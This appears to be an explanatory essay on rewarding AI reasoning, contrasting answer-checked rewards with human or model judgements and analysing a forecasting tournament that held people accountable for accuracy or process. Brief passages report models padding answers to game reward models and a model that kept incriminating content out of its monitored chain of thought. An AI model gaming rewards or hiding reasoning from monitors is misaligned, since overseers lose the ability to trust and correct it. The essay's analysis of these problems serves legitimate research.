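# Rewarding AI Reasoning: Human-Judged Usefulness versus Scored Accuracy

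## Two ways to reward reasoning

A language model is a program that produces text a small piece at a time, having learned from a very large body of writing what tends to come next. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. For example, a model might work through some arithmetic before giving a number, or list the reasons a ceasefire might fail before giving a verdict. This written reasoning is also called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Developers have two broad ways to decide when to reward a model. They can check its answer against a known result, or ask people whether the reasoning and the answer are good.

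Both ways use reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each one and changes so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. Through this training, OpenAI's reasoning models learn to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes one common method. The model writes several responses to the same problem, and a checker gives 1 to each correct response and 0 to the others. If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25. The training program subtracts that average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.43, which gives the correct responses about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. It then adjusts the model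 to make responses like the correct ones more likely and responses like the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that problem. Because each response gets a single number, training also reinforces mistakes made partway through a response that ends correctly.

### The scored signal and the judged signal

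A *scored signal* is a reward computed by comparing an answer with a known result. In a multiple-choice exam, for example, the marker checks answers against a key and ignores how the student reached them. For a language model, the known result may be an answer key, a set of tests for a program the model wrote, or an event that has since happened. In papers, training that rewards only the checked final answer is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A plainer name is *answer-only training*. The reward takes little computation and needs no human annotators, and Gupta and Joshi write that the method now underpins most open reasoning models. Some developers have a second language model compare the response with the reference answer. This is still a scored signal because the reward depends on a known result, though the second model can make mistakes.

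A *judged signal* is a reward based on a person's opinion of the reasoning or answer, or on a model that stands in for that opinion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One response gives a sentence of plain advice, while another has headings, quick tips for tonight and a list of daily habits. The question has no answer key, so someone has to say which response they prefer.

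Developers usually train on such preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. First, they train a model that can follow users' questions. Second, they collect human preferences and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts a label or a human rating. Third, they train the first model by reinforcement learning, using rewards from the reward model.

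Annotators usually express preferences by choosing between two candidate answers, and researchers commonly fit these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. The model gives the two answers scores r₁ and r₂, and the chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Companies still pay people to make these choices, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists preference selection among its crowd workers' tasks.

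### Where the two signals disagree

For example, a shirt costs $40, and the shop takes 25% off, then a further 20% off the reduced price at the till. The correct price is $24. The table shows four responses a model might write to this problem and the reward each signal would give them if the person judging doesn't know the answer or work it out.

| | Reasoning convinces the reader | Reasoning does not convince |
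|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | "A quarter off leaves $30. A fifth off that leaves $24." Scored signal: pays. Judged signal: pays. | "A quarter of 40 is 12, which leaves 30. A fifth off that leaves $24." Scored signal: pays. Judged signal: does not pay. |
| **Answer wrong** | "25% and 20% make 45% off. 45% of 40 is 18, so the shirt costs $22." Scored signal: does not pay. Judged signal: pays. | "40 minus 25 minus 20 is −5, so the shop owes you $5." Scored signal: does not pay. Judged signal: does not pay. |

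The two signals give the same result for two of the four responses. The scored signal also rewards the $24 answer reached through two errors that cancel out, and the judged signal also rewards the $22 answer, which is wrong but sounds fine. The table is a simplification, since a careful rater, or one with the answer key, would reject the $22 answer. But people often want a model's help with questions for which they have no answer key.

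Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, count solutions like the one with the cancelling slips as *trace errors*, which are solutions with a correct final answer and at least one wrong step. They count these separately because an answer key can be used to filter out bad reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, but not bad reasoning that leads to a right one. Whether the checker has failed in such a case depends on what its designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, then a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a *false positive*, meaning wrong or unsound work that a check accepts. Human raters also produce false positives, such as the $22 shirt.

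An occasional false positive does little harm when the only purpose is to grade an exam, but it matters more in training, which produces more of whatever earned the reward. According to Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) applies the law to reward models, where too much optimisation for the learned score eventually undermines the goal behind it. For example, the survey notes that users tend to prefer long responses to concise ones and that reward models learn this preference, so a model can raise its reward by padding.

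### What "good reasoning" can mean

Someone who praises a model's reasoning may mean that every step is correct. They may instead mean that readers find it useful because it helps them decide, learn, or see what they had missed. Or they may mean that the model relied on the written steps to produce its answer.

A solution can easily have some of these qualities without others. A correct proof doesn't help a reader who cannot follow it. Uesato and colleagues make a similar point about teaching, where an answer without an understandable explanation may confuse a student more than it helps. A shopper might find the $22 solution useful even though its central step is wrong. And a model might have seen the shirt problem many times in its training text, produce $24 from memory, and write two lines of correct arithmetic that it didn't use to get the answer. Those lines could well be useful, but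 they would misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

Whether a model relied on its reasoning matters most to people who read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI monitors its models' chains of thought for this purpose. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information.

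Experiments on rewarding reasoning measure different things under the same name. Annotators who mark the steps of a maths solution measure correctness, while readers who rate a forecaster's *rationale* (the written justification for an answer) measure usefulness, or at least how useful it looked to them. To learn whether a model relied on its reasoning, researchers have to intervene, for instance by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions that the model used it. A gain on one of these measures is weak evidence of a gain on another.

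### Whole answers, single steps and who does the judging

*Outcome supervision* gives feedback on the final answer alone, while *process supervision* gives feedback on each reasoning step. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outcome reward is 1 if the checker finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise, while a process reward is the sum of the scores for each step, given the steps before it. If a fifteen-step solution fails at step nine, the outcome reward is a single 0, which doesn't show where the error occurred. Process rewards can locate the error, but they are usually easier to exploit than a trustworthy answer check. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that step scores usually come from a learned reward model, which can be biased or badly calibrated and which the model in training can learn to game.

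A developer chooses between outcome and process supervision separately from choosing between a judged and a scored signal. Outcome supervision uses a judged signal when a person picks the better of two complete responses without marking any step. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes process supervision with a scored signal, in which a program checks claims inside the reasoning. A reward model can learn from either people's ratings or an answer key.

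Step labels can themselves be human judgements. Uesato and colleagues had no reliable program for deciding whether an intermediate step was correct, so they showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. Every step before the mark counted as correct, and every step from the mark onwards as incorrect. The researchers removed about a fifth of the data because some annotators agreed too little with the others and some problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. People disagreed over which steps were wrong even though the problems were grade-school arithmetic and they could see a worked answer. These labels are much less subjective than a preference between two essays, but they still involve opinion, which matters for any comparison of maths models trained on final answers with models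 trained on checked steps.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes how later researchers moved towards labelling steps automatically, without annotators, using Monte Carlo roll-outs. A program stops a solution after a given step, has a model finish it many times, and counts how often the result matches the answer key. This label measures how promising a step is, which is a little different from whether it is correct. If the model reliably recovers from a mistaken step, that step will still get a good label.

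Human judges are slow and expensive, and models now do much of the judging. The same paper gives three examples from Chinese developers. In DeepSeek-V4's training, the model being trained also grades responses against a written rubric. Kimi K2 critiques its own responses by comparing them in pairs. Kimi K3's judge writes a rubric, then ranks the candidate responses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. The developers did not report, for any of the three models, whether the judge's scores are calibrated, that is, whether the responses it rates 80% likely to be better are better about 80% of the time.

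A model judge can also be biased toward a particular style of reasoning. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to grade reasoning during training, and the trained model often drifted into informal thinking out loud. The paper suggests that the judge was rewarding a self-questioning style as a sign of care, with less regard for whether the claims were true. If so, model judges can reward convincing wrong answers, as human judges can.

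### Scoring a probability

Marking forecasts right or wrong is too crude. If the day stays dry, someone who gave rain a 75% chance has not made a mistake, and someone who gave it a 99% chance did worse. The standard remedy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Two versions of the Brier score are in use, and they differ by a factor of two. One squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, giving a score from 0 to 1. If a forecaster says 75% and the event happens, the gap is 0.25 and the score is 0.0625. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the original version for weather forecasts. It adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome. A 75% forecast also gives the event a 25% chance of not happening,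 so the score is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125, on a scale from 0 to 2. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues) works through the same 75% example on the 0-to-2 scale for a geopolitical forecasting tournament. A forecaster who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale and 0.5 on the 0-to-2 scale, so a reader who confuses the two can easily mistake a good forecaster for a useless one.

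In Brier's example, a forecaster made ten forecasts of rain, and it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the 0-to-2 scale. Forecasting 30% every time, which matches the overall frequency but takes no skill at telling one day from another, would have scored 0.42.

Weather forecasters in Brier's time could "play the system", as he put it, by announcing something other than what they believed to get a better score. Squaring the error removes that incentive because it makes the score a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other report gives as good an expected score.

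The Brier score passes the stricter test. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports f. On the 0-to-1 scale, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so only an honest report gives the lowest expected score. With a true belief of 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, hedging to 50% gives 0.25, and exaggerating to 100% gives 0.30.

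Other rules that look just as sensible are worse at encouraging honest forecasts. If the penalty were the plain gap without the square, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest forecast and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the rule would reward exaggeration. A rule that scores only whether the forecast fell on the correct side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper. Lying wouldn't improve the forecaster's expected score, but saying 51% or 99% would earn the same as an honest 70%.

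Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best average score, by their own beliefs, when they report those beliefs honestly. A sensible forecast can still score badly on a single question. A well-founded 90% forecast gets a poor score of 0.81 on the 0-to-1 scale the one time in ten that the event doesn't happen, so it takes many questions to separate skill from luck. The score also doesn't depend on the reasons behind the forecast. Brier began his paper with an old complaint among meteorologists that the forecasts with the best scores may not be the most useful ones. A later forecasting tournament addressed a version of this issue by rewarding some people for their accuracy and others for their reasoning.

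## Forecasters rewarded for accuracy or for their reasoning

Psychologists have compared these two kinds of reward in people for decades as forms of *accountability*, which means having to answer to someone for one's work. Under outcome accountability, people answer only for their results, while under process accountability they answer only for how they did the work. For example, a hospital could judge its surgeons by how many patients survive or by whether the surgeons follow recommended procedures. Process accountability is broader than the process supervision that developers use on models, because an evaluator can judge the work as a whole without marking each step.

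### The case against rewarding outcomes

Most of the early laboratory evidence favoured process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviewed experiments in which people who had to explain their decision process gave better-calibrated probabilities, searched for information more thoroughly, and were less likely to let past investment keep them in a failing plan. Psychologists suggested that pressure for results makes people anxious and rigid in their thinking, while people who answer for their procedure feel safe as long as they can defend it. A demand for accuracy also gives no guidance on how to be accurate.

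Patil and colleagues doubted that these findings would hold in real organisations. In most of the experiments, people in the process condition did not know which procedures their evaluators liked, so they had reason to think carefully enough to satisfy anyone. An employee with a rulebook, by contrast, can just follow it, even where it is wrong. The experimenters may also have shown the process participants more respect. They often promised those participants an interview about their thinking, whereas in several studies the outcome participants could only earn a cash bonus.

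Other experiments found a limited benefit or none. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability improved judgement in fairly simple tasks but not in more complex ones. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), 144 people learned to estimate how toxic various bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. In 20 of the 250 practice rounds, some participants had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. On new bugs, their typical error was 6.2 on a 50-point scale, against 5.5 for people who explained nothing, and the statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that explaining made no difference. A simpler version of the task with 110 people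 gave the same result. Having to explain an estimate did make people less confident in it.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, thought the laboratory tasks were a poor guide to uncertain work. Luck played little part in the tasks, so a good method led fairly reliably to a good result. Most experiments lasted a single session, which left little time to learn from mistakes, and the experimenters knew the right answers in advance. In world politics, luck matters a great deal and nobody knows the best method.

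Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, noted that US intelligence agencies' official standards for analysts mostly concerned process, such as describing the quality of sources and arguing logically. Supporters of process standards argue that analysts should not suffer for events nobody could have foreseen, and that people game outcome measures. At the food company H. J. Heinz, for example, division managers got bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to make growth look steady. Critics reply that process standards can become a ritual in which analysts focus on looking rigorous. Tetlock and Mellers wrote that nobody knew how much more accurate the analysts could become, and they recommended forecasting competitions to find out.

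### The tournament

Both of them later worked on such a competition, a forecasting tournament sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency. The accountability experiment ran in the tournament's fourth season, from August 2014 to June 2015. Chang and colleagues recruited 1,850 people through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Of these, 94% had completed four years of higher education, and about two-fifths had taken part the year before. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. For each question they answered, they gave a probability, could add a rationale, and could revise their forecast until the question closed.

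Everyone took the same 90-minute online course. An earlier version had improved accuracy in previous seasons. The course's CHAMPS KNOW guidelines included looking up how often similar events had happened, revising forecasts as news arrived and reviewing past mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned people to three conditions, and the last part of the course explained what each person would be held accountable for.

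The researchers told the 619 people in the outcome group to be as accurate as possible, using any method they liked. They told the 609 people in the process group that they would be accountable for the quality of their forecasting process, and that bad luck on a question could not hurt their score. For the 622 people in the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally. About a third of each group worked alone and the rest worked in teams, but the researchers found no sign that teamwork changed the effect of accountability, so they combined their results.

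A control group, not counted among the 1,850, was not held accountable for either accuracy or reasoning. Its members forecast the same questions on a separate website, without training or feedback.

### How the process score worked

The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it came from counts of what forecasters did. The researchers chose behaviours that correlated with accuracy in data from the first three seasons. These were the number of forecasts per question, the number of links in each rationale, clicks on news stories within the website, and the number of *key comments*, rationales that their writers had marked as particularly useful. For teams, they added measures such as the length of forum posts. The researchers took the logarithm of each count, so that going from one link to two earned as much as going from ten to twenty. They then weighted the counts equally and rescaled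 the total so that the lowest scorer got 0 and the highest got 50. Forecasters knew the general method but not exactly which behaviours counted, which made the score harder to game.

The other half came from readers, who were forecasters from another part of the tournament. They had taken the same training as the writers and were not competing with them. They rated key comments from 1 ("not at all useful") to 5 ("extremely useful"), based on how much a comment helped with their own forecast and how insightfully it applied the guidelines. They did not see the writer's name or probability. On average, about eleven people rated each comment. The researchers corrected for harsh and lenient raters, then converted the ratings to a score out of 50.

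The outcome group's reward was therefore based on scored accuracy, but only half of the process group's reward was based on ratings. The other half depended on counts of activities that the researchers had chosen because of their past link with Brier scores. If the process group did badly, the cause could be the ratings, the counts or both.

### What happened to accuracy

To compare the groups on 135 questions, Chang and colleagues averaged each group's forecasts for each question on each day, then scored those averages. The table gives the results on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better.

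| Group | What people answered for | Feedback during the season | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Accuracy | Brier scores and accuracy ranking | 0.28 |
| Hybrid | Accuracy and process equally | Brier scores, ranking and process scores | 0.30 |
| Process | Process score | Process scores, and how questions turned out | 0.33 |
| Control | Nothing | None | 0.41 |

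On a yes-or-no question, someone who gives 63% to the correct answer scores about 0.28. A score of 0.33 corresponds to about 59%, and 0.41 to about 55%.

The researchers also reported the gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores across questions. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The outcome group led the process group by 0.23, and the hybrid group led the process group by 0.15. Neither lead is likely to be due to chance. The outcome group led the control group by 0.49.

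The outcome group's lead over the process group also grew with time, mostly over the life of each question. The statistical model in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* implies that, early in the season, the gap was about 0.02 when a question opened and 0.06 when it closed. Over the whole season, it grew by only about 0.01. The outcome group seems to have made better use of news as a question developed, even though the process score rewarded people for forecasting often. The model's margins of error are probably too narrow, because it appears to treat each day's score on a question as a separate observation, and a group's average forecast rarely changes much overnight.

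Chang and colleagues repeated the analysis using the distance between forecast and result without squaring it. On that measure, the gap grew by about 0.10 over the season, which looks like a much larger effect. But forecasters can score better on this measure by exaggerating, so some of the growth may have come from the outcome group's forecasts becoming bolder without becoming better.

Individual forecasters differed less than the group averages did. The Brier scores of people in the process group were about 0.018 worse than those of people in the outcome group, a difference that was only just statistically significant, and plain distance showed no reliable difference. The individual gap was close to zero on the earliest questions and about 0.04 on the latest. People in the hybrid group were as accurate as people in the outcome group throughout. In another analysis in the paper's *Appendix*,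 limited to people who attempted at least five questions and adjusted for question difficulty, the process group was about a tenth of a standard deviation behind, which is still small but much less likely to be chance.

The gap between the group averages was thus about three times the gap between individuals. The arithmetic of averages may explain why. On any question, the squared error of an average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, so for a given level of individual skill, a group does better when its members disagree more. The larger group gap suggests that people in the outcome group disagreed more. Guidelines that pull everyone towards similar answers could produce that pattern, but the two analyses weight forecasts differently, and the researchers did not compare how much the members of each group disagreed.

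### Was outcome accountability "twice as effective"?

Chang and colleagues concluded that, relative to no accountability, outcome accountability was "about twice as effective at improving accuracy as process accountability". They reasoned that the outcome group's lead over the process group (0.23) was about half its lead over the control group (0.49), so process accountability must have helped about half as much. But these figures are Cohen's d values, each calculated by dividing by a different spread, so they are hard to compare. In Brier points, the outcome group beat the control group by about 0.13 and the process group beat it by about 0.08, a ratio of roughly 1.6.

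Even that ratio depends on a weak control group. The researchers recruited its members through news coverage of earlier seasons and asked less of them before they could join. The methods section describes a random split of these recruits between the control and a second outcome group that got about 15 minutes of training. But according to the results section, the researchers did not assign people to the control at random, and the groups were poorly matched. Either way, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the control and the process group.

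Some of the differences may not matter much. The second outcome group scored 0.28, almost the same as the main one, so the separate website and recruitment do not seem to have made people worse forecasters when they were accountable for accuracy. Another outcome group, which took no training, scored 0.27, so a lack of training is unlikely to explain the control's poor result. But the control also received no feedback, and people without feedback may lose interest or stop updating. The experiment can't separate the effect of missing feedback from the effect of being accountable.

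Chang's doctoral thesis, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), gives another reason for caution. In its studies, accountability generally did not improve performance on tasks involving a lot of chance, and sometimes made it worse, although certain types helped in some contexts. The thesis gives world politics as an example of such an environment. The ranking of the three randomised groups is therefore much better supported than any estimate of how much better each did than it would have without accountability.

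### Problems with the comparison

The outcome and hybrid groups had a stronger reason to care about their accuracy, but they also had better information about it. They received a Brier score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. People in the process group learned how questions turned out but didn't get their Brier scores until after the season. They could have calculated the scores themselves, since the training explained the rule, but probably few did. Some of the outcome group's advantage may therefore come from feedback rather than from the incentive.

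Feedback on the rationales was also late. For the first three months, the process group saw examples of highly rated comments but not its own ratings. According to a sample letter in the *Appendix*, ratings might not arrive until the end of the season because the researchers still had to check that they were reliable. For a good part of the experiment, then, forecasters didn't know how they were doing on half of their score. This was a handicap, but it cannot easily explain why the individual gap was larger on later questions, after ratings had started to arrive.

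The same letter, though addressed to people in the process group, includes the words "you will be judged on the accuracy of your forecasts (outcome)". The rest describes the process score and promises recognition for "Super Process Analysts", so this line looks like a leftover from the outcome group's version. If the researchers sent the letter with those words, some people in the process group may have thought that accuracy counted, which would have made the groups more alike and the measured gap too small. The line may also have just confused people.

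More people dropped out of the process group. Among those working alone, 78% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the outcome group. This would have inflated the process group's scores if the least committed people left, but could have lowered them if good forecasters left because they disliked having others judge their reasoning.

Finally, the researchers tested only one version of process accountability. They acknowledge that they had only one chance to design the system, and that a critic could always blame the guidelines, the slow feedback or a poor fit with the task. They respond that they built the score from three seasons of data and from training that had worked before. This was a serious attempt, but a score based on readers' ratings alone, or one with detailed advice on each guideline, might have given a different result.

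### Why the process group fell behind

Before the experiment, Chang and colleagues expected process accountability to help at first, because guidelines protect beginners from common mistakes. Telling people only to be accurate, in a comparison they quote, is like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. Over time, they expected guidelines to discourage experimentation. People who answer for process can stay safe by following standard practice, and may spend too much time checking their thinking against it, while people who answer for results can try things and keep what works. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, describe the two dangers in a changing environment as sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them.

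The long-run prediction came true, but little of the predicted early advantage for process accountability appeared. It had only a very small lead on the plain-distance measure when the first questions opened.

The explanation has less evidence behind it than the result, because the researchers did not measure how much people experimented. Forecasters who reported using more of the guidelines were more accurate, to about the same degree in all three groups. If following the guidelines had made the process group rigid, one might expect heavy use to help that group less, but it did not. The process group also had a stronger incentive to use the guidelines, yet was the least accurate of the three. Perhaps careful people are both more accurate and more likely to use the guidelines, in which case rewarding their use does not make anyone more careful. People in the process group may also have spent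 time writing for their raters that others spent forecasting. We can't tell from the experiment which of these explanations is right.

Chang and colleagues expect process accountability to do better where standard practice leads more reliably to good results, or where coordination and efficiency matter most. They add that jobs with such clear rules are the easiest to hand over to an algorithm. They think their findings apply best where uncertainty is moderate and people get many questions with clear answers.

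The hybrid group shows that people can be held accountable for their reasoning and their accuracy at the same time. Patil and colleagues had warned that hybrid systems often fail because people concentrate on one goal and neglect the other. In the tournament, adding accuracy to the reward closed about three-fifths of the accuracy gap between the process and outcome groups' average forecasts, and the whole gap between their individual forecasts. The researchers tried only an equal split, so other weightings might do better or worse. Researchers have since tried similar mixtures on AI models.

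### From forecasters to models

Parts of the human explanation do not carry over to an AI model in training. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of worrying about an appraisal or feeling insulted by an evaluator. An AI model also does not need protection from bad luck, as a human worker might. Tetlock and Mellers describe a simple economic model in which a worker's output is effort plus luck, and pay is a salary plus a bonus for output. The more luck matters, the more a cautious worker prefers a safe salary to a bonus. Luck still adds noise to an AI model's training, but developers can reduce that noise by using many more questions than the 137 in the tournament.

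The forecasters also had reasons to be accurate that did not come from their rewards. People in the process group had volunteered for a forecasting tournament, knew the goal was accuracy, and saw how their questions turned out. Many probably cared about accuracy whatever the researchers told them. A model trained only on readers' ratings learns nothing from them about what later happened, and training keeps adjusting it towards whatever readers like. This is a reason to expect ratings and accuracy to diverge more in models than they did in people, but it is an argument by analogy that only experiments on models can test.

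The difficulty of choosing what to reward applies more directly to AI. In earlier seasons, some behaviours were correlated with accuracy, and the researchers reasonably built a score from them. But a forecaster may include many links because they have done the research, and rewarding links can lead forecasters to add them without doing the research. Similarly, some models pad their answers to get higher scores from a reward model.

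The process group did improve at something the researchers rewarded. Readers rated its rationales somewhat more useful than the outcome group's and changed their own forecasts more often after reading them, even though the process group's forecasts were slightly less accurate.

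## What readers' ratings of forecasts measured

Readers in the accountability experiment gave 105,216 ratings to 9,812 rationales. Half of the process score came from these ratings, so the experiment's result depends partly on what made readers call a rationale useful.

Chang and colleagues compared writers' average ratings. Writers in the outcome group who worked alone averaged about 2.3 on the five-point scale. The hybrid group averaged 0.14 points higher, and the process group 0.17 points higher. Working in a team raised a writer's ratings by 0.19 points, slightly more than being in the process group did.

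### Length and the checklist

The researchers then adjusted for the length of each writer's rationales and for how many of the ten CHAMPS KNOW guidelines the writer reported using. This shrank the process group's lead over the outcome group in readers' ratings to 0.01 points and the hybrid group's to 0.05, and neither lead was reliably different from zero.

The process group wasn't necessarily padding its rationales. Someone who looks up how often similar events have happened has more to write about. If accountability made rationales more useful by getting people to do that work, adjusting for length would still remove the group's advantage. The adjustment can therefore show that the group's higher ratings were linked to longer rationales, but it can't show whether those ratings were deserved.

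### What readers did with the rationales

Readers could also revise their own forecasts. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether a no-fly zone over part of Syria would be announced. One forecaster gives it a 15% chance, citing the hundreds of aircraft the zone would need, its cost of about $1 billion a month and the lack of a United Nations mandate. A reader who had forecast 30% rates the rationale 4 out of 5, moves to 15% and credits the rationale for the change. The event did not happen, so the reader's Brier score on the 0-to-2 scale improves from 0.18 to 0.045.

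Readers updated their forecasts after 10.6% of readings of process rationales, 9.9% of readings of hybrid rationales and 8.2% of readings of outcome rationales. About 85% of updates improved the reader's accuracy, and the average gain per update did not differ reliably between the groups. At those rates, 1,000 readings of process rationales would produce about 90 updates in the right direction and 16 in the wrong one, compared with about 70 and 12 for outcome rationales.

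This is the experiment's best evidence for rewarding reasoning. Since each update helped by about the same amount, readers gained nearly 30% more from each reading of a process rationale. An organisation that scored only the process group's own forecasts would miss this benefit, because it shows up in other people's forecasts.

The 85% figure probably overstates how much the rationales helped, because someone who returns to a question near its deadline can often improve a forecast just by noticing that nothing has happened yet. The researchers did not compare updates made after reading a rationale with those of similar people who returned to a question without reading one.

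*Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017) used the same tournament to test whether the highest-rated rationales helped most. Across 8,498 rationales, those with higher ratings tended to lead to updates more often, with a correlation of 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. But among the 4,317 rationales that led to at least one update, ratings had almost no linear relationship with whether the updates improved accuracy (a correlation of 0.01).

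Many of those rationales had led to only one update, so their measured benefit was noisy enough to hide a modest relationship. The researchers therefore also tested a statistical model on 500 rationales with more than three updates each. The model predicted benefit from a rationale's words, grammar and topics, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.21 with the actual benefit. Predictions based on length alone had a correlation of 0.02 with benefit but 0.59 with ratings. Readers tended to give high ratings to rationales that cited news articles or discussed oil prices. The rationales that improved forecasts more often used words such as "though" and "whereas", which connect one consideration to another.

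More persuasive explanations do not always help readers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made decisions with help from an AI system's predictions. Explanations written by a language model appeared to make them rely on the predictions more, but did not make their decisions meaningfully more accurate, even though the predictions were fairly good. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw a neutral explanation or only the prediction.

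### The case for written reasons

Still, a bare probability is hard to act on when the news changes. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 20% chance of becoming law. If the forecaster also explains that the bill has a 50% chance of getting through committee, then a 50% chance of passing a vote and an 80% chance of being signed, a lobbyist can raise the forecast to 40% as soon as the committee approves it, or dispute any of the three figures.

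*The Challenge of Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022) asked national security professionals why US intelligence agencies had not systematically adopted crowd forecasting, which often beats traditional analysis. The main barriers were bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probability estimates, and ignorance of what crowd forecasting platforms could do. Including written reasons with forecasts might make decision-makers more interested, but it probably wouldn't overcome the bureaucratic politics.

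Some professional forecasters argue that the facts, reasons and models behind a forecast are often worth more than the forecast itself. Tournaments give people little incentive to write these down, because a forecaster with 30 to 50 questions to answer usually gains more from a rough look at another question than from explaining the last one. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, counted 424,764 rationales from the tournament's four seasons. The ten most common short phrases made up about 175,000 of them, and "Affirming prior forecast" alone appeared more than 37,000 times.

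Written reasons can also improve a crowd's forecast. In *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021), researchers combined many people's forecasts into a single answer each day. Using the written justifications as well as the probabilities improved that answer, except in the last quarter of the time a question was open, perhaps because the probabilities already reflected most of what people knew by then.

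A good track record might satisfy people who ask for reasons mainly because they don't trust the forecasts, but the lobbyist needs to know what would change the forecast. A stronger objection to relying on written reasons is that they may not be the real ones. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues note that forecasters may leave out whatever is hard to put into words, or justify a number after choosing it.

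### Better forecasters and better forecasts

More accurate forecasters tended to write rationales that readers found more useful. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.27 between a writer's Brier score and average rating, which is negative because lower Brier scores are better. Ratings accounted for about 7% of the variation in accuracy (the square of the correlation), so many forecasters got ratings much better or worse than their accuracy would suggest.

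Karvetski, Huang and colleagues reanalysed 58,104 of the tournament's ratings, covering 5,190 rationales on yes-or-no questions. Among the 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales, the correlation between average rating and accuracy was 0.40. For single forecasts, it was only 0.07. The ratings were therefore some help in identifying good forecasters, but very little help in deciding which forecasts to believe.

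Luck explains part of this gap, since much of it averages out over many forecasts. But luck can't explain all of it, because a different way of scoring the same 5,190 rationales reached 0.23. Disagreement between readers doesn't explain much of the gap. Two readers' ratings of the same rationales had a correlation of only 0.33, but each rationale had about eleven ratings. By the standard formula for averaging, the average ratings from two separate panels of eleven such readers would correlate at about 0.85.

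The readers mostly agreed with each other, but on things that had little to do with accuracy. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with a rationale's length (the square root of its word count), but length had almost no correlation with the forecast's accuracy (−0.03). Readers also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign of a poor forecast after the researchers accounted for other features. They couldn't see the writer's probability, though, which would have made overconfidence easier to spot. Readers were better at recognising bad work, since accuracy rose with the rating among the lowest-rated third of rationales but had no clear relationship to it above that level.

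Reinforcement learning rewards an AI model for single responses, so if a developer used ratings like these as the reward, the relevant figure would be closer to 0.07 than to 0.40.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor incentive

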